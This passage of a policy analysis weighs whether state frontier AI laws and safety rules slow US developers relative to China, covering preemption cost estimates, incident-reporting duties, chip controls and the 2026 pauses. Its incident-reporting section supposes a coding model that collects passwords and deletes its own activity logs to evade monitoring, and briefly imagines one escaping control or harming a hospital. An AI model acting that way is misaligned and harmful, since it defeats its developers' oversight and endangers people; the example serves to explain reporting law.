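Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. China would have to refrain from attacking before America reached superintelligence, and then accept American terms. The American government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead and resist using the technology to rule its own people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, argues that no race to general AI is yet under way, so a country that adopts this plan takes on those dangers before it needs to.

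The chance of gaining a short lead is a poor reason to put off safety rules, even if Aschenbrenner is right that such a lead could be decisive. A government that planned to regulate only after winning the race would have to write rules, hire people who could test the models and persuade its companies to slow down, all within the few months when AI was changing fastest.

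## Does a patchwork of state laws slow frontier developers?

People who say that state laws are slowing AI down usually begin by counting bills. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, based on a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures last updated on July 10 of that year. States enacted all three frontier laws after that date, so the 131 include none of them.

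Other counts differ, probably because trackers define AI laws differently. Consumer Federation of America (2025) found 219 laws, most of them in states that Trump won in 2024. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* cites a count of 136, only 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. Legislators were just as busy in 2026, introducing over 800 bills in 44 states by March 20, according to Free State Foundation. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports more than 1,500.

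No patchwork of frontier laws has been in force yet, so no one has been able to measure its effects. In 2026, frontier developers had only one frontier safety law to follow, California's, while an employer that uses hiring software in ten states may well have ten laws to read. New York's law and Illinois's duty to report incidents both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law does not require large developers to publish safety plans until 2028.

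Frontier developers also sell chatbots and image generators, and many of the other state laws apply to those products. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of this burden in place because it would displace only state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA, which CFO Dive says lobbies for companies including Google and Meta, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Only $39 billion of this would be lower spending. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster economic growth.

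The $39 billion is a saving on consultants, accountants and other professionals who work for the government, at a cost of about $1.3 trillion over the decade. CCIA says that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, and assumes that a single set of rules would raise the use of AI by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent gain, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion. But the multiplication is correct only if 20 of every 100 workers start using AI because of preemption. If half of the workers already used AI and the number of users grew by 20 percent, only 10 of every 100 workers would be new users, and the saving would be half as large. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 percent under either reading.

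The tax figure has a much bigger problem. CCIA bases it on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon projects that generative AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. CCIA uses the same 1.5 percent as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without it, then assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of the additional output.

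The $561 billion figure is therefore correct only if state laws would otherwise eliminate everything that generative AI adds to the economy until 2035. CCIA itself says only that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without preemption. If preemption were responsible for a fifth of AI's contribution, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, and if a hundredth, less than $6 billion.

Arnon also makes a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits and revenue are different measures, but it is odd for one change in the law to bring in more money than Arnon expects the whole technology to save.

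CCIA had published a lower estimate only six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Savings on contractors | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra economic output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
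| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because CCIA used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth. Neither version measures what any state law costs a company or separates frontier AI laws from other state laws. The estimate is in effect a forecast of AI's value to the Treasury, and it provides almost no evidence about SB 53.

### Looking for better evidence

Official analysts have mostly estimated what frontier AI laws would cost the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) examined an earlier version of SB 53 that still required audits from 2030. It expected the state's Department of Justice to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, mainly on eight employees. It did not estimate developers' costs.

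The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing frontier AI companies. It estimated the state's costs at tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties on the industry would generally cover. It said it was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment in response.

New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. Suppose each state's office spent $5 million a year and five companies split the cost evenly. Each company would pay $2 million a year to the two states combined, or 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. The company's own lawyers and safety staff would cost more, but no frontier developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with state frontier laws.

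Part of that spending would happen anyway. In the bill that put the RAISE Act into its final form, New York's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made published safety plans an industry practice, but that the plans were inconsistent and sometimes too thin (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The report can be part of the "system card", the document on testing and safety that developers often publish with a new model.

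None of the three laws makes a company wait for a state's approval before it releases a model. A developer's own safety plan could still delay a release, because the states can fine the developer for breaking the plan. If it has promised to finish a month of biological tests before any release, it has to finish them. But the company chose how long to test, and it can revise the plan if it publishes and explains the change.

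Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an industry-commissioned analysis by Encina Advisors (2024) warned that California's AI companies might find it attractive to move to another state. Moving would not exempt a developer from the present laws, which cover any developer whose models people can use in the three states, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. The company would also have to give up its customers there. No frontier developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model from California because of SB 53. Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but because of a federal export order.

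There also seems to be no study comparing investment in frontier AI before and after SB 53 took effect. Such a study would be hard to do well because the law covers every large developer at once, leaving no similar companies to compare them with, and because investment also depends on chip supply and on what investors expect AI to earn. If spending rose in 2026, it might have risen faster without the law.

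### Reporting one incident to three states

An example shows the duplication better than these totals do. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, that a model its engineers use to write code has been collecting passwords and deleting entries from its own activity log so that the monitoring software would not show it. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and nobody has been hurt. The company concludes that this behavior makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

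The California, New York and Illinois definitions of a critical safety incident all cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's definition is almost word for word the same as the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, and both follow California's.

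| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline in this case | Tuesday, February 16 | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. |

The states want nearly the same information: the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, and a short description in plain language. One report, written by Thursday morning and sent to all four offices, would satisfy them all. The company could correct it later, since New York and Illinois both accept amended reports.

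In New York and Illinois, the time limit starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If its lawyers debated until Wednesday evening whether the extra risk was "material", most of the allowed time might already have passed.

If the model had used the passwords to shut down a hospital's ventilators, all three states would require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One call to the FBI might satisfy all three. If the model had escaped the company's control without deceiving or hurting anyone, none of the states would require a report.

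The duties in this example overlap but do not conflict. If each of the four copies required $50,000 of legal work, the total of $200,000 would be 0.001 percent of the developer's revenue. Distraction is probably a more serious problem, because the engineers trying to contain the model would also have to explain it to lawyers during the first three days. A federal law would not necessarily spare them this, since the FRONTIER Act also has a 72-hour deadline.

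Sending the report to four offices does give hackers more places to steal it from, and the report describes how a model got past its developer's monitoring. Using one federal office instead would reduce that risk. New York and Illinois exempt these reports from public records requests, but the exemptions don't protect against theft.

The differences are larger outside incident reporting. A large developer must file a statement about its ownership every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit, and the developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company can meet all of these requirements at once, but it needs more staff to do so.

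Like California, New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, though the developer must send the state a copy of each report. Illinois would treat compliance with a suitable federal law as compliance with its whole Act, but only if the federal law also requires comparable audits. If Congress passed a strong enough law, much of the duplication could disappear without preemption.

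### What an older patchwork cost

Data breach notification is the closest precedent. The fifty states' laws differ on deadlines, which data are covered and which officials must be notified. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares the RAISE Act's 72-hour rule to breach notification.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2023 covered 553 breached organizations in 16 countries and found that the average breach cost $4.45 million. Notifying customers, regulators and others accounted for $370,000, or about 8 percent. American companies may well pay more than this average. But differences between state laws can explain only part of what a company spends on notification, because a single national law would also require it to notify its customers.

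The comparison with breach notification fits incident reports fairly well, though if anything it overstates their burden. A hacked retailer may have to contact millions of people in fifty states, while the developer in the example contacts four offices. But a company has few duties under a breach notification law until something goes wrong, so the comparison can't show how burdensome the rest of the frontier laws will be. Those require a developer to write a safety plan, report on each new model and, in Illinois, pay an auditor every year.

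### Small firms

Advocates for small businesses cite figures about other kinds of law. The App Association (2025), a trade group, relies on an EU-funded study of European rules, in which compliance made up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its AI Act. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so the projection cannot be tested. The worry behind these figures is reasonable, since a ten-person company cannot easily follow many different laws on hiring software, but measured costs are missing here too.

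The frontier laws directly affect few start-ups, because few start-ups train frontier models. A start-up that further trains someone else's model falls outside New York's definition unless it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. Illinois's wording is slightly less clear on this point, and a start-up's lawyers might want the state to confirm it.

Start-ups could still pay indirectly if developers raised their prices. Suppose the three laws together cost a developer $50 million a year, which is probably an overestimate, and the developer passed the full cost on to customers who pay it $20 billion a year. Its prices would rise by 0.25%, so a start-up that spends $200,000 a year on its AI models would pay $500 more.

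### Laws that states have not passed yet

The three frontier laws are similar partly because New York dropped a ban from the final text of its RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState.

The two laws are similar now but could diverge even without a new statute. New York's office may write rules that require more information from developers, such as what they did after an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California instead relies on recommendations to its legislature when definitions need updating.

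States already regulate chatbots for children differently. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* covers research that found inconsistent definitions and requirements could make it harder for developers to comply. The same could easily happen with frontier AI laws once twenty states have them.

*AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raises a different concern, arguing that the worst ideas for AI laws are spreading quickly from state to state. If that is right, state laws may become more alike, and the problem will be that they are all too strict. A single federal rulebook would not solve that problem if Congress adopted the same ideas.

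More companies will also come under these laws. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some of the companies developing these models will be far smaller than OpenAI. They will have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but not safety plans. Filling out three sets of forms is a bigger nuisance for a firm with 40 employees than for Google.

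Industry's concern about the future is therefore better founded than its claims about the present. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, told a Washington audience in May 2026 that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states' laws differ (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). State laws would really slow a developer if they controlled when it could release a model. If three states each required their own 30-day test before a release, and each refused to start until the previous one had finished, the developer would lose three months on every model. A federal floor that reserved power over releases for Washington would prevent this without displacing anything in the three laws states have passed.

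## Would safety rules cost a country its lead?

A rule that delayed American models by two weeks would hardly matter if the United States led China by two years, but it would matter a great deal if the lead were three weeks. Most measurements from 2026 put the lead at four to eight months. A rule's effect on the lead also depends on whether it delays each finished model or slows the research behind all of them.

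### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026) uses a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results, then looks up when American models reached the same level. It tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models.

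The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones that a developer could not have trained on.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3 percent. These figures can't be converted into months, because the size of the gap depends on the test, and any two good models look close on a test that both nearly ace. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 and 99 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but 44 and 78 percent on a test of rewriting software in another programming language.

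The strongest claim that China has caught up concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But government testers found that K3 was clearly weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that this put K3 about six months behind in cyber skills.

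Both findings could be right. In the Businessweek article, most of the seven models tested built a working website for an imaginary coffee shop, and K3 did it for $11.91, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. A six-month lead at the frontier may not matter to a customer who wants a website, but it might matter to a military commander.

These measurements all compare release dates, which probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 discusses another problem, caused by the gaps between releases. If a Chinese model from July scores between two American models from January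 and April, the lead could be three months or six. Fitting a smooth trend line, as CAISI does, is a reasonable compromise.

### Open models are not the same as Chinese models

Some of the shortest estimates compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer.

| Measured by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
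| CAISI | DeepSeek's V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The third row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. Both models are open and Chinese, so the two kinds of gap are nearly the same here. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise placed GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall.

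But the gap between open and closed models can close while the national lead remains, and vice versa. OpenAI has released open models, and Alibaba sells access to a closed one. If Meta let anyone download a model as good as the best closed one, open models would catch up with closed ones, but the United States would still have the best models. If a Chinese company secretly matched the best American model and kept its own closed, the United States would lose its lead, and open models would be as far behind closed ones as before.

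The gap between open and closed models is the better guide to how long defenders have before criminals can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones, but it is a poor guide to whether America could adopt a safety rule without losing its lead.

### A delay and a slower pace

Suppose the United States leads by four months, and a new law requires two weeks of testing before each release. Every American model comes out two weeks later than it would have. But developers keep working on the next model during the test, so the delays don't accumulate. The lead falls to three and a half months and stays there.

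A rule that slows research is different, because it shortens the lead further every month. If American progress slowed by 5 percent, each month of work would produce 0.95 months of progress at the old pace, while China still made a full month's progress. A four-month lead would shrink by 0.05 months each month and be gone after 4 / 0.05 = 80 months. With a 20 percent slowdown, it would last 20 months. A seven-month lead would last 140 months at 5 percent and 35 months at 20 percent.

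A test can also slow the pace of development if it interrupts research. Suppose a developer takes ten weeks to build each model and uses each one to help build the next. If it had to wait for a two-week test to finish before using a new model even internally, each cycle would take twelve weeks. Progress would slow by a sixth, and a four-month lead would be gone in two years. Legislators who want to protect the lead should therefore let research continue during a test whenever that is safe.

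### If the follower learns from the leader

Chinese developers plainly learn from American models, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. By that comparison, if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would slow down too, at least in part.

Some of this learning is ordinary science. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible also encourages others to try it.

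Another channel is distillation, which Toner (2026) describes in Senate testimony as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions, in breach of its terms of service.

The Institute for Progress, whose work ChinaTalk relies on, estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about six and a half months of the American lead. On past trends, that lead should be about 13 months, because leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. The evidence is thin, and Chinese developers may owe more to clever engineering than this estimate implies. ChinaTalk doubts the engineering explanation, since developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

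Suppose half of any American slowdown is passed on to China because there is less to copy.

| Rule | If China learns nothing from American models | If half the slowdown is passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week test before each release | Lead settles at 3.5 months | Lead settles at 3.75 months |
| Progress slows by 5% | Lead lasts 80 months | Lead lasts 160 months |
| Progress slows by 20% | Lead lasts 20 months | Lead lasts 40 months |

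ChinaTalk concludes that longer tests before release might not shrink the true lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. That is plausible for distillation, which requires access to the model. But the delay would not stop a spy inside the company, who could copy a model during the test.

ChinaTalk argues that limits on research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Amodei also treats the lead as room to slow down, but there is no agreement on how much of it the country should keep. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

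### Chips

Decisions about chips can change the lead by much more than a two-week test would. If 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. If Chinese developers doubled their computing power while that of American developers stayed the same, the lead would shrink by about three months, or by about half that if distillation still made up half the difference.

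The same reasoning suggests that some safety rules would slow a country less than they sound like they would. A rule that took away half of the computing power American developers use for frontier research would also set them back only about three months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the past relationship between computing power and progress will continue.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. On that estimate, $16 billion buys a Chinese developer about as much computing as $10 billion would have bought without the controls.

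Washington has not enforced these limits consistently. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in just over three days.

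None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the approvals are hard to reconcile with the administration's case against safety rules. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

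Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this, and a week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping supply China with banned chips. Members of both parties want to put stricter controls in the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

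These measures may already be having an effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes Chinese developers under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. An increase from seven months to nine would be about four times the delay caused by a two-week test.

### Electricity, researchers and copying

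China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian thinks this matters less than it seems. Industry uses nearly two-thirds of China's electricity, and cheap power can run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones China lacks. Electricity could become a bigger advantage if China learned to make enough good chips of its own.

The evidence on whether America is keeping its lead in AI researchers is mixed. Qian cites research finding that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to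 the United States has fallen by 89 percent. If that continues, visa rules could eventually reduce America's lead more than safety laws do.

Stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by as much as six months if the institute's estimate is right. Anthropic says hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around these safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a gray market in China that resells access to Claude. Developers cannot easily hide the code their models write, because customers pay for it, and software is where Chinese models have come closest to American ones.

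CNAS (2026) warns that gains from distillation could matter more once AI speeds up AI research. A federal rule requiring developers to check who their customers are would take some time to follow, but it might protect the country's lead.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In 2026, developers stopped some of their own work for safety reasons, mostly after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

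| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Several weeks, disclosed August 31 |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Announced in late September with no end date |
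| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, according to a Reuters report of September 28 |

Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, Mark Zuckerberg said in September.

The August pauses did not visibly damage the American lead. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Anthropic, the company best placed to benefit from OpenAI's difficulties, is also American. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same week OpenAI announced its wider pause.

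Delaying one company can shrink its lead much more than the country's. Suppose OpenAI were four months ahead of China and Anthropic three and a half. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop OpenAI's best model for 45 days and then for another 90. OpenAI might lose its whole lead, but the country's lead would shrink by only two weeks, because Anthropic would carry on. A rule that stopped every American developer at once would shrink the country's lead much more.

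The pauses are still weak evidence of what longer ones would do. Most were short, and work on other projects continued. Training and testing a model takes months, so the effects of a delay in September might not appear until 2027. China Daily called the gap in October the smallest on record, while Ahmed thought in November that it might widen. Several other things also changed in those months. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some kind of slowdown, but El Financiero reported that it was unclear how one would change the balance with China.

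People can easily mistake a rival's good publicity for a gain, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 shows. The model came out on June 16, four days after the export order against Fable 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported praise from Silicon Valley and comparisons with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Three weeks later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December.

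### China's own rules

Chinese developers also have rules to follow. They must pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and they must register their algorithms with the government. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, explains what the assessment involves. A company must check at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. It must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must answer acceptably at least 90 percent of the time and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.

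Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and since July 2026 they have had to follow rules for chatbots that imitate people. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, whereas New York and Illinois give frontier developers 72 hours.

These rules are more burdensome than the American state laws in one way, because they require approval before a release. But most of the Chinese tests screen for forbidden political speech, discrimination and other harmful content. China's official AI safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but the framework and the commitments are voluntary.

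America's measured lead already includes the effect of China's own rules. If China's checks delay each model by a month, they account for one month of America's seven-month lead. A two-week American test would reduce the lead to six and a half months, and it would fall to five and a half if Beijing then dropped its checks. American officials who fear that any rule will give China the lead rarely count the delay caused by China's rules.

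### What other industries can teach

Most research on whether regulation harms competitiveness concerns pollution. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. A company that has to reduce its waste may find that it was throwing away materials it could have used. Similarly, a required safety test might reveal a fault that would have driven away a developer's customers.

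The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney answered in the same journal that companies already have good reason to look for profitable savings. If many existed, companies would not usually need a regulator to make them look. Their argument is the stronger one when applied to AI developers, who already test their products heavily and compete for customers who care about reliability.

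Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the later evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found that countries with stricter rules could lose some trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mainly in energy-intensive industries, but that these losses were small compared with the effects of other influences. The rules also encouraged cleaner technology, though usually not enough to offset what companies spent on complying. Abiri cites this review and Porter and van der Linde's article in arguing that safety rules need not slow AI developers much. The review gives much stronger support to the claim that the costs are small than to the claim that rules pay for themselves.

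Other studies have found larger effects. In France, many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) that companies just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growing would bring them under the rules. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5 percent. If safety rules slowed American AI by 5 percent, a four-month lead would last more than six years, even with no copying. The comparison is loose, though, because a developer with $490 million in revenue and a chance to earn billions is unlikely to stop growing to avoid writing a safety plan.

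Requiring approval before sale probably holds back new products more than any other kind of rule. After Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, the number of new drugs fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed most of the decline on the law, though other researchers have disputed how much it contributed.

Requiring approval can also delay a leader more than its followers. Ariel Dora Stern studied American medical devices in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) and found that the first device of its kind spent about seven months longer in review than later ones. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference, but reviews were much faster once regulators had published clear guidelines. If Congress required approval for frontier models, it could protect much of the American lead by having CAISI publish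 its tests and standards before developers finished training.

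## What competitive framing has done to safety rules

Even if safety rules would barely reduce a country's lead, the fear of falling behind could stop its government from adopting them. Critics of describing AI as a race think this has already happened. But politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons can also cite competition with China, so when a rule is weakened amid talk of a race, that talk is not necessarily the cause.

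Republicans would probably have repealed President Biden's AI order even if nobody had ever called AI a race. Trump called for global dominance in the order he signed to replace it in January 2025, but his party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. There, Republicans complained that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and the passage did not mention China.

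Timing can eliminate some explanations for a government's cuts to AI rules, but comparing AI with other subjects helps more. If a government cuts its rules on farm pollution in the same year as its rules on AI, a race to build AI is unlikely to be the main reason. The choice of AI rules to cut also matters, because officials who feared losing a race would start with rules that delay the most capable models and worry less about rules on hiring software. Their private discussions would be better evidence still, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

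Race talk does not always work. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws cited competition with China and still lost badly.

### Talk of rivalry in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The 15 hours of testimony covered subjects ranging from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony by theme.

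Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs that senators took up: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned them against China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies. Leach argues that such talk made light regulation seem American and left little room for criticism.

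Her study is good evidence that this argument was common in Congress, including among Democrats, before Trump returned to office, but much weaker evidence that the argument changed anything. Leach worked alone and chose illustrative quotations without counting them, so readers cannot tell how often rivalry came up. She gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry made up either just under half or nearly two-thirds. Some passages she files under nationalism, such as Sam Altman's request that new laws spare small companies and researchers, do not concern other countries.

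The senators' next move also fits her account poorly. Leach writes that Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI down or limit the power of the companies building it. But in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body that would license companies developing the most advanced models. Their proposal also included export controls to keep advanced AI from China and other rivals. So two senators who took the rivalry seriously wanted much stricter rules than the industry did. Congress never passed their plan, but we cannot tell from Leach's evidence whether talk of rivalry was one of the reasons.

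### Europe postpones some rules and keeps others

The European Union provides a better test because it changed a law it had already passed. Under the AI Act, companies that made or used "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or lending, were due to face new duties from August 2, 2026. Similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to follow a year later. A package of amendments called the Omnibus, which took effect in late July 2026, delayed the first set of duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2, 2028.

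The campaign to cut Europe's rules began with a fear of falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on competitiveness for the European Commission. He attributed most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology, and complained that the EU had around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer, but not in the rules on general-purpose models.

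In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, estimated that the technology industry was spending 151 million euros a year lobbying the EU over digital policy.

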